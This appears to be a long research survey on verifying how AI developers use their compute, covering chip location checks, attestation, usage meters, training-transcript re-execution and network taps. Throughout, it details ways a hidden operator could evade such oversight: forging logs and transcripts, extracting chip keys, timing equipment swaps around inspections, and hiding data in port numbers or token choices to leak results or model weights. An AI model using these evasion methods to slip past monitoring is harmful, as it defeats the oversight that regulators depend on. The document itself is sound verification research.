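Nvidia first presented the tool as a way to keep GPUs running. Before releasing it, Nvidia described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this might limit its use against smugglers, who have no reason to opt in.

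On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the previously optional tool for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, outside the United States. These companies would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The tool remains optional for AI developers that run their own GPUs in the United States.

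Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 deployed data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't say how many chips it has sold in total, so the share covered is unknown. It is probably small, since Nvidia's technical post mentions hundreds of thousands of GPUs in the company's own cloud alone. In the announcement, Nvidia also didn't give a start date or say what would happen to a neocloud that refused.

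Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 and H800 in the earlier examples are Hopper chips, so the tool could collect their utilisation readings but couldn't provide a signed check of their firmware.

The requirement works because neoclouds want to keep buying chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, who would readily promise to install the tool if that helped get GPUs approved. Developers face no such pressure to provide experiment logs, but a GPU seller could demand usage records for their old chips before supplying new ones. The pressure would be weaker on a developer that already had all the chips it needed, because those chips would keep working without the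 agent.

### What a location check adds

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported this before the release. According to TechInformed's summary, the software estimates which country a chip is in, much as other internet location services do. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* adds that the software combines the delay with attestation data.

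Such a check relies on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. The reply has to depend on the chip's own key, because otherwise another computer could send it.

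Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is usually enough to identify a country, but it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles from Singapore's centre.

A location check can't show who is using a chip or what for. The invented developer runs its 21,600 hidden experiments on chips that are where they should be, so even a perfect location record wouldn't help find the experiments.

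### Would the Chip Security Act or TRACE produce usage records?

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some checks on exported chips compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check, a periodic inspection or another option. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations, which are presumably formal statements by a company rather than cryptographic reports from a chip.

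The mechanism has to show whether somebody has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination, but none of this would produce usage records. A regulator that wanted records of GPU-hours would need a different law, especially for chips that never leave the United States.

The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Lawmakers were negotiating over whether to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a 3 December report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China and that committee members wanted in the defence bill.

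The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had agreed privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Its announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account easy to believe, at least for approximate location checks.

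TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) comes closer to recording activity. The security company OPAQUE developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, Poireault (2026) describes it as a signed receipt for what an AI agent did. Each record links the environment where the agent ran to the software, the applicable policies, the class of data handled and the tools used. Because hardware attestation backs the record, TRACE could address one of K-Veritas's gaps, which is that an operating system controlled by the author can give false readings.

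TRACE builds partly on the same draft for transparency logs as Emirdag's agent records. These logs would help expose later changes to the records. If launching a training job counted as using a tool, a verifier could learn whether an agent had launched it. Poireault doesn't list GPU-hours or FLOP among TRACE's contents, so a regulator would have to find the compute totals elsewhere.

The Linux Foundation took over governance of the specification in August 2026. Its software library had nearly 135,000 downloads in the ten weeks after its introduction in June, but automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many organisations use it. TRACE is voluntary, and if the invented developer ran an agent without it, the agent would leave no receipt.

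### When the chip's owner is the suspect

In 2025 several academic teams published research that undermined attestation on servers an attacker can physically access. The research focused mainly on Intel and AMD processors, but it also affected Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on such a processor to protect the program that uses the GPU.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said physical security around the servers could reduce the risk. These answers are fairly reasonable for a cloud customer, who mostly fears curious administrators and remote hackers. The cloud company also has its own reasons to keep strangers away from the machines.

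But the hypothetical developer owns its machines and controls access to the building. It also employs hardware engineers, who have the whole quarter to work on them. Nvidia recommends physical security, which assumes that whoever guards the server is honest, but here the guard works for the company under investigation. If the developer extracted a chip's key, it could sign false reports, and the verifier could not detect the fraud by examining them.

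The verifier would therefore need physical measures of its own, such as tamper-evident seals on the servers, cameras, or inspectors who open a random selection of machines. Rehman objects to the House text's call for "periodic" inspections because an organisation that knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. A developer that had modified 50 of its 1,250 servers could replace them with unmodified ones for the day of the inspection.

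Attestation still makes cheating harder. One administrator can change a number in Slurm in a minute, but extracting keys from many chips requires specialists, who might later reveal what they did. To hide a single server, though, the developer would need to compromise only eight GPUs and the server's processors.

### The manufacturer and the missing chips

A verifier that accepts Nvidia's attestations trusts Nvidia. The company certifies the keys, approves the firmware and runs the service that returns a pass or a fail. It could in principle certify a key that belongs to no chip, or approve firmware with a hidden flaw. A verifier could run the checks on its own computers, but would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

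American regulators might accept relying on Nvidia's signature, although the company's record on export controls is in question. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers wanted answers from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about advanced chips that had reportedly reached China. The Chinese government would have more reason to object if an international agreement relied on an American company's signature. Nvidia could reduce the problem by recording every device certificate and approved firmware hash in a public log, as certificate authorities do with website certificates. Outsiders could then notice if a chip had an unexpected second certificate.

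Sending detailed readings to Nvidia also creates a secrecy problem. Nvidia supplies many competing AI developers, and readings from a whole cluster would show when a developer started a large training run and how efficiently it ran. A developer might prefer to send the readings to a regulator, or to keep them and send only cryptographic commitments.

Attestation cannot reveal a chip that never reports. If the hypothetical developer enrolled 10,000 GPUs and kept another 500 in a different building, all 10,000 would pass attestation and their records would be complete. Nvidia's sales records could reveal the other 500, but not chips the developer had bought second-hand or borrowed from a partner. Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's products, so a developer could also move its hidden work to another maker's chips.

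### A signed meter for compute

A hardware usage meter would fill the gap in Nvidia's signed evidence. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes one design, in which each chip logs its own operations. A simpler version would need only a counter that rises with every operation and that nobody can reset. When a verifier sent a challenge, the GPU would sign it together with the current count.

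For the eight-GPU job in the Slurm example, which came to 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, each GPU's counter would rise by about 1.1 × 10^19. The verifier would subtract the previous reading from the new one. If a GPU missed a month of reports, the next reading would still include that month's work, so an operator couldn't hide the work by temporarily disconnecting the GPU from the network.

Such a meter could expose the server that Slurm listed as broken. Eight H800s running for 90 days at a utilisation of 0.25 perform about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so their counters would have risen by that much instead of barely changing. The developer could claim that the GPUs were destroyed and never present them again, but it would then be eight chips short, and the verifier could ask to see the broken ones.

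With a meter on all 10,000 GPUs, the developer could no longer report half of its experiments as idle time. It could still record them as training, because a FLOP is the same operation in both cases. The fuller design would help detect this, since each chip would also log which other chips had contributed data. Large training runs connect thousands of GPUs, so 2.16 million hours of supposed training on groups of eight GPUs would look odd. If the developer merged the experiments in pairs, the counters would not change.

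The records would be cheap to store. If every GPU signed one reading an hour and each report took up a kilobyte, the invented developer would produce 21.6 million reports in 90 days, or 21.6 GB. The counters probably wouldn't add much to the price of a chip either, since Nvidia's GPUs already measure their own utilisation and can already sign reports. The larger expense would be designing a counter that keeps its count when the power fails and resists its owner's attempts to turn it back, and paying outside experts to attack it.

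How long a meter would take to introduce depends on whether it needs new circuits. Fleet Intelligence gives a rough timeline for software alone. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, published its technical post on the general release in May 2026, according to Martin, and announced the first requirement to use it that November. Based on that timeline, a meter that signed existing counters through a firmware update might take a year or two. New circuits would have to wait for a future generation of chips, probably several years, and developers would keep using their old GPUs in the meantime. Replacing 10,000 GPUs early would cost the invented developer $300 million, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

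A firmware meter would be available sooner but would be easier to defeat, because its readings would be only as reliable as the firmware and the secrecy of the signing key. Either kind of meter would measure only how much arithmetic a chip had done. If a developer showed an accurate total of 10^25 FLOP and said that all of it went into one model, the verifier couldn't tell from the meter whether that was true. Some proposals would therefore have chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that an auditor could repeat part of the training and compare the results.

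## Training logs that an auditor can partly re-run

A model's final weights depend on nearly everything about its training, including the data and their order, the code, the settings and the random starting values. If a chip saves some of the weights at a random moment, that fragment is good evidence of which training run the chip was working on. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a monitoring system around this idea. The system would let governments check that nobody had used large numbers of AI chips for a training run that broke agreed rules.

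### From a hash on a chip to a training run

The system has five steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses the work, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage, and keeps a hash of the copy. Shavit's calculations assume one such snapshot every ten days.
2. The operator keeps a *training transcript* of every run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights at intervals).
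3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a list of all the chips the operator owns. They check the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator supplies the transcript that explains it.
5. A verifier restarts the training from a checkpoint shortly before the snapshot, repeats it with the recorded data, and compares the result with the snapshot.

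The timing has to be random because an operator that knew the timing could load harmless weights just beforehand. Without a rule about starting weights, the operator could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights that a known random number generator produces from a short seed, which the verifier can check.

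Besides relying on the firmware, the system can't show what exempt chips did. Shavit acknowledges that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because firmware can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the invented developer secretly continues a training run for 10^25 FLOP past a legal limit, over 90 days. Let C be the number of chips it owns, H the extra compute, a the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T the number of days, and r the number of snapshots per chip per day. The run needs at least H/(aT) chips. A randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot from it with probability

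q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−rT))

If the inspectors visit once, at the end, the number of chips they must inspect to catch the run with probability p is

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit assumes that a chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second without interruption. At that speed, the run needs 1,286 of the developer's 10,000 GPUs, and nearly all of those 1,286 will hold a snapshot after 90 days. Inspecting 17 GPUs gives a 90% chance of catching the run. Real chips achieve less than their peak speed, so the run would need more of them and be easier to catch.

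The formula counts only compute past the limit because a snapshot taken before then would be evidence of a legal run. It assumes inspectors know about every chip. Shavit shows that running on fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, and that using more chips for less time raises that chance.

The method could work even on a global scale. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month would take about 232,000 inspections a year. About 232 inspectors could do this, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

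### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

The fifth step is the hardest, and Shavit left part of it as an open problem. A verifier can't practically repeat every training run in full, so it needs a less compute-intensive way to tell a real transcript from an invented one.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed such a method in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who trained a model. Even if a thief has copied the final weights, only the owner has the checkpoints from training. The owner saves a checkpoint every k steps and records which data it used in between. To save compute, the verifier re-runs only the segments in which the weights changed most, and accepts them if its results are close enough to the saved weights.

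Later papers showed that forging a transcript that passes this check can take less computation than honest training, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*. The forgeries generally exploited choices the method left open, such as the starting weights and the training data.

A regulator has a harder problem than a court deciding who owns a model. Jia and colleagues regard a forgery as harmless if it takes as much compute as training the model. But a developer hiding a forbidden run has already trained the model, knows the true transcript, and might willingly use that much compute again to produce a convincing false one.

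However, the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, so the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing them. Shavit also suggests that the developer commit to the data and settings before training starts. No snapshot exists at that point, so the developer can't tailor a false transcript to one.

### Checking the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two tests that need less computation. For the first, the operator hashes all its training data and uses the result as the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes both, so a forger can't adjust the data to steer training towards weights it already has. The operator can add a short number of its own choice to run several experiments on the same data.

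The second test relies on memorisation. A language model predicts text slightly better if it has just trained on it. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts. In a genuine transcript, M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, and then made false checkpoints by averaging two real ones. The false checkpoints lacked this pattern, and testing 1% of the data was enough to show it.

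Together the new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, so a verifier can apply them to every segment. They can also detect when a model was not trained on some of the data in its transcript. This would be useful against the hypothetical developer, which might pad the transcript of a large training run to account for the GPU-hours used by its hidden experiments.

The memorisation test can't detect training on undisclosed data, because the verifier doesn't have the text to test. Re-running a segment that used the data would reveal it, but only if the verifier picks that segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of undisclosed data added to a few segments would escape detection. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash the data in advance. This is a serious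 limitation, since developers use reinforcement learning to train the agents that now do much of their research.

### Why an honest re-run gives different weights

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

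A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models may combine the results in different orders. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), even the same hardware can produce different numbers if it schedules the work differently.

These differences grow during training because every step starts from the result of the previous one. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier repeatedly with the same starting weights, data order and settings. After one step, the difference between runs was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After the full 78,000 steps it was 96%, so a repeated run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations reduced the final difference to 57%, but it slowed training, lowered accuracy and didn't help with a larger classifier.

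A verifier therefore has to re-run short segments from saved checkpoints. Honest results rarely match exactly, so comparing hashes isn't enough. The operator hands over the recorded weights, and the verifier checks that they match the committed hash and measures how far they are from the weights it computed.

### Exact and approximate re-execution

A developer can avoid the mismatch by fixing the order of every operation. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn did this for a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, which it trained on 48 H100s in about a month. Gensyn's software fixes the order of the sums, the data and the random numbers, so anyone can re-run a training step on a different kind of machine, including a single consumer GPU, and get exactly the same bits. The hashes then match, and an auditor doesn't have to allow a margin of error that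 could hide cheating.

Training with this precision took about five times as long as with an optimised standard program on 48 GPUs, and 6.8 times as long on eight. Hashing the model's state after every step added about six seconds per step, though Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of that delay. If the invented developer's large training runs took five times as long, they would need 65 million GPU-hours, three times what its cluster supplies in 90 days.

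A verifier with the same GPU model could require only that results repeat on that hardware, which might take less computation. *Hawkeye* instead reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU. This could avoid slowing the developer's training and move the extra work to the verifier.

*TAO* (2025) instead accepts small differences in results. It sets an error limit for each type of operation, so the operator can keep its fast GPU code. If two parties disagree about a result, a series of comparisons narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little compute to check.

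A tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for differences between honest runs, which can also let some cheating pass. Nguyen and colleagues tested approximate re-execution on three kinds of small network, each with at most about 500,000 parameters. They set each tolerance as a fraction of how far the weights moved during a segment. For image classifiers, the GPU's results varied so much that this fraction ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. One partly invented segment passed because 35 of its 50 steps were genuine. The same check still rejected about 3% of honest runs of that kind.

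The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trained its own reference model. Re-running ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. A verifier that could reuse one reference model for many similar experiments would need much less compute per experiment.

A faulty chip could also make an honest developer fail a check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies that found at most about 30 random memory errors per billion hours of device operation. The verifier can handle such rare errors by repeating any failed check.

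### How many segments to re-run

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments in a log is false. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − f, and k independent choices are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of segments that are false | Checks for about a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
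| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.08% | 3,740 |

For small f, the verifier needs about 3/f checks, however long the log is. The last row corresponds to the secret eight-GPU project if the developer records its 17,280 GPU-hours as part of other work and the verifier samples in proportion to GPU-hours.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this formula with experiments. It predicts that ten checks will miss 35% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are invented. In the experiments, the checks missed 31% to 49% of these runs, depending on the network. With three tenths of the segments invented, the formula predicts that 3% will be missed, and the checks missed 2% to 4%. Statistical tests on the training measurements that the forger reported were hardly better than chance at spotting these runs, so the verifier had to re-run segments to catch them.

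The formula assumes that every false segment fails when the verifier checks it, and that the developer can't predict which segments will be checked. If the verifier announces its choices as training proceeds and the developer knows there will be ten, the developer can invent everything after the tenth without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking each segment independently with the same probability. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts from the final weights of the previous one. Otherwise the developer could present genuine segments from one run and the final model from another.

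In the false record that moves the hidden experiments to training, 2.16 million of the 15.12 million training hours are false, or about 14%. If the developer invented segments to fill those hours, 20 checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the developer could instead claim that every genuine segment took 17% longer than it did. A re-run would still reproduce the weights, and the developer could attribute the extra time to restarts or a slow network. Re-execution is therefore much weaker evidence of how many GPU-hours a computation used than of what it produced, for which it is good evidence.

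### When every recorded experiment is true

If the developer truthfully records 21,600 experiments and leaves out the other 21,600, no entry is false, so f = 0. The chance of detection is then 1 − 1^k, which is zero for any number of checks k. The verifier could use 2.16 million GPU-hours to repeat every recorded experiment and still not detect the omissions.

SciCheck allows such omissions by design. Scientists can try as many settings as they like without recording anything, and they post a plan only for a run they want verified. The ledger includes rejected runs but not this earlier exploration. A researcher who tried twelve learning rates could post only the best one, as they could with K-Veritas.

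Shavit's system can reveal omissions because the chips store hashes whether or not the developer records the run. The 21,600 hidden experiments would leave about 9,000 snapshots. If the developer ran them all on the same 1,000 GPUs, inspecting 22 of its 10,000 GPUs would give a 90% chance of finding one of those 1,000, which would hold about nine hashes that match no honest transcript. Shavit focuses on large runs, but the system requires transcripts for small ones too, since a hash alone doesn't show how large a run was.

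The eight-GPU project would be much harder to find by inspection. It would leave about 72 snapshots, but on only eight chips, so a 90% chance of finding it would take about 2,900 inspections. If the chips instead sent signed hashes to the verifier's server, the verifier could compare every hash with the transcripts. Shavit thinks remote reports might be enough for most operators, but not for one with the resources to break into its own chips.

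### One large run or thousands of experiments

Checking a large run requires trading storage against repeated compute. If the invented developer's 12.96 million training hours all went into one trillion-parameter model, and each checkpoint took 12 bytes per parameter, every checkpoint would add 12 terabytes of storage. Saving more checkpoints would shorten the segments between them, so each segment would take less compute to repeat.

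| Checkpoints | Storage | GPU-hours for 300 checks | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 petabytes | 3.9 million | 30% |
| 10,000 | 120 petabytes | 390,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 petabytes | 39,000 | 0.3% |

Shavit observes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. Choi and colleagues suggest a way to get short segments without storing so many checkpoints, though nobody has yet shown that it is secure. The verifier would choose a long segment and have the developer repeat it on its own cluster, saving more checkpoints this time. The verifier would then choose one of the resulting shorter segments, and continue until a segment was short enough for the verifier to re-run.

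Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage differently. The developer commits to a batch of checkpoints with a single Merkle root, learns which segments the verifier wants, and then deletes the rest. They calculate that this reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but the verifier has to choose segments in the way they suggest so that its early choices don't reveal later ones.

The invented developer's experiments need less compute and storage. Repeating 300 of them in full would take 30,000 GPU-hours, or 0.14% of the cluster's capacity, and cost $90,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If each experiment trained a model with a billion parameters, storing two checkpoints from each of the 43,200 experiments would take about a petabyte.

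Setting up the re-runs is harder. A large training run has one main program and one dataset, so the verifier can prepare once and then check any number of segments. Each of the 300 experiments might need its own code, data and software versions. Many experiments don't train a model. For experiments that crashed, the verifier would have to decide what counts as reproducing the crash.

Snapshots also suit large runs better than small ones. An average experiment that uses eight GPUs for 12.5 hours has only about a one-in-three chance of producing a snapshot. Taking one per chip per day would raise this to 98%, but it would interrupt large training runs ten times as often. All the chips in a run may have to wait while one saves its weights.

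### Who gets to see the code

To re-run anything, the verifier needs the developer's code, data and weights. To keep these secret, Shavit would have the developer first provide only hashes of its transcripts. The developer would later load the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster would check the files against the hashes, re-run the chosen segments and report only whether they passed.

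*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The infrastructure would also have to be large enough to hold the developer's biggest model. The report's appendix estimates that logging weights on chips is one to five years away.

A developer would find the arrangement easier to accept for one large run than for thousands of experiments, which would put most of its new research ideas on a shared machine. Passing the check would not show that the developer had labelled an experiment correctly. Someone would have to read the code to confirm that, or both sides would have to agree on a program to classify it.

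Shavit warned in 2023 that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that governments might not be able to upgrade or even find them. A verifier would have to measure those chips from outside, for example by monitoring the data passing through their network cables or the power they draw.

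## Network taps and power measurements outside the chip

Even a chip with no security features needs a data cable and a power cable. A verifier can attach its own measuring equipment to both, and the operator can't change the readings by editing the chip's firmware or usage counters.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to check the data cables. It is a working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes. The method is meant for an agreement between rival countries, such as the United States and China, that would not trust each other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies the device that would sit on the cable, called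 a Secure Gateway Device.

### One prompt, from the cable to the audit

A *network tap* copies the traffic that passes through a cable, such as a prompt that a research agent outside the monitored cluster sends to a model inside it.

1. The prompt enters the cluster through a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets (the small pieces in which networks carry data), without working out what they contain.
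3. The tap sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator an identical copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else left.
4. Both parties store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tap adds no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
5. The operator keeps the original traffic and writes a *manifest*, a list of what each group of packets contained.
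6. Months later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to deliver the original traffic and the manifest entry to a closed environment, a small set of isolated computers in the operator's own building.
7. Those computers check the traffic against the hashes and the manifest, re-run the model on the prompt, and look for signs of forbidden use.

The closed environment would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The computers would release a result only if all the sets agreed. If they found nothing wrong, the result might contain only the hashes they checked, so the verifier would never read the prompt.

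The manifest has to be precise about which tokens each hash covers. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. Without a record of where the second answer was cut, the operator couldn't rebuild the 150 packets that produced the hash.

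If the operator can't supply traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If the traffic matches but the re-run gives a different answer, either the operator described the work falsely or there was a technical fault, and the verifier has to investigate. Cankaya leaves open how the two sides would settle such a case.

The sampling odds are the same as for re-run training segments. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records.

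### Hidden messages in permitted traffic

A dishonest operator could hide the results of secret work in ordinary traffic. For example, a computer chooses a port number when it opens a network connection, and choosing 5000 or 5001 can signal a 0 or a 1. At 1,000 connections a second, this could send about 10 MB of hidden data a day.

The Secure Gateway Device replaces such numbers with random ones. Each party commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither party can choose the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message.

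Hidden data is harder to remove from the model's answers. Honest runs differ slightly in rounding, which leaves an operator some freedom to hide data in the choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 GPUs serving answers at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-executing the computation exactly would remove most of this freedom.

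An experiment's result can contain far less data than a model. Reporting which of twelve learning rates worked best takes four bits. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could convey up to 13 bits by cutting off one long answer at a chosen word and blaming a hardware failure. They regard this as a minor leak, which is reasonable if the secret is a model's weights, but 13 bits are enough to report the results of three such experiments.

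The invented developer might not need to send any results out of the cluster if its 21,600 hidden experiments improve a model that it trains there. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that a tap at the edge of a data centre doesn't directly prevent hidden work and only makes it harder to get the results out. They hope that re-running enough samples would show that the declared work left no time for anything else. That would be difficult to show for the invented developer's cluster, which is idle for a tenth of the quarter.

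The verifier could also misuse the hashes, since anyone can guess a short enough text from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues would prevent this by having each hash cover more text, for instance 100 packets.

### Guards, cameras and fibre splitters

All of this works only if no data can get around the tap, whether through a second cable, a radio transmitter or an employee with a hard drive. Cankaya therefore proposes continuously monitoring who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the taps' cables and the outside of the building. Sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sounds, and inspectors would examine randomly chosen equipment.

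The two sides need to inspect only simple parts together. An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused side by side, which an inspector can check under a microscope. Chips are much harder to check. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The tap design avoids the need for shared trusted chips by letting each side use its own and compare the outputs.

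Cankaya thinks keeping hidden transmissions below kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them entirely. That limit would make stealing a large model impractical. But even at one bit per second, a hidden transmitter could send 86,400 bits a day, enough for 21,600 four-bit experiment results.

Guards and cameras also have to keep working for years and are probably more intrusive than anything else an AI company would have to accept. A national regulator might accept weaker safeguards than two rival governments would, since it can also question employees and punish a company that lies.

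### A target of 1% and a simulation

Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%. For the hypothetical developer's 10,000 GPUs, at $30,000 each, those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. The targets are based on what companies and governments might accept, and nobody has built a system that meets them.

Storage is the only large expense that Cankaya and colleagues have estimated in detail. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs that only answered prompts, with each token in its own wrapper of about 200 bytes, would send out 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that data would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, which they estimate is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The invented developer uses a tenth of its cluster for inference, so at the same rate it would need 3.1 petabytes for the quarter, or about €56,000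 of drives. The estimate excludes the cost of guards, inspectors and the closed environment.

The only test so far is a simulation written in Python, which handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-GPU cluster would send about 320,000. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the parts already exist. Other researchers have converted a network switch into a device that removes hidden messages at 100,000 megabits per second, and the German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, uses 60 programmable devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. These examples are good reasons to expect that engineers could build the gateway, but they don't show that it would withstand a government trying to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

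Cankaya has since described the draft as "already outdated", partly because zero-knowledge proofs now look more practical. Such a proof lets an operator show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data, which could make the closed environment unnecessary. The forum version of the draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 GPUs serving a model with 13 billion parameters. Setting aside 100 of those GPUs would allow about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed that day, the operator could show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same number of proofs.

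Commenters on the forum raised two objections that better proofs wouldn't answer. First, if the software that looks for forbidden use often raises false alarms, a cheater can hide among them until the verifier learns to ignore them. Second, the system covers only data centres that the verifier knows about. Cankaya agreed that unknown data centres are an important problem but left them outside the scope of the draft.

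### Why training is harder to tap

A prompt and its answer are short, readable text. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret without a record of the data and the model. They send these numbers over the cluster's internal network, which carries far more data than the cables to the outside world, and a device that delayed this traffic would slow the training.

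A verifier outside the building wouldn't detect this traffic. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that a training cluster's external traffic consists of occasional downloads and uploads, which an operator can eliminate by disconnecting the cluster.

Cankaya suggests two ways of placing the taps. For inference, the verifier could draw a boundary around each group of a few hundred chips, so that the heavy traffic stays inside and only prompts, answers and files cross it. For training, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. Alternatively, the verifier could tap the internal cables and record random samples. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating whether simple optical splitters work at the speed of those cables.

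In the forum discussion, Cankaya said that it probably makes sense to start with inference and to rely on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready. A regulator interested in AI research would need the methods for training first, because most of the invented developer's 43,200 experiments would involve some kind of training, and an audit of a finished model can't reveal how many experiments came before it.

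### Kimpson's clamp around a power cable

Measuring electricity is much simpler than capturing traffic. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around a cable supplying an Nvidia H200 GPU. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and didn't depend on any software running on the GPU.

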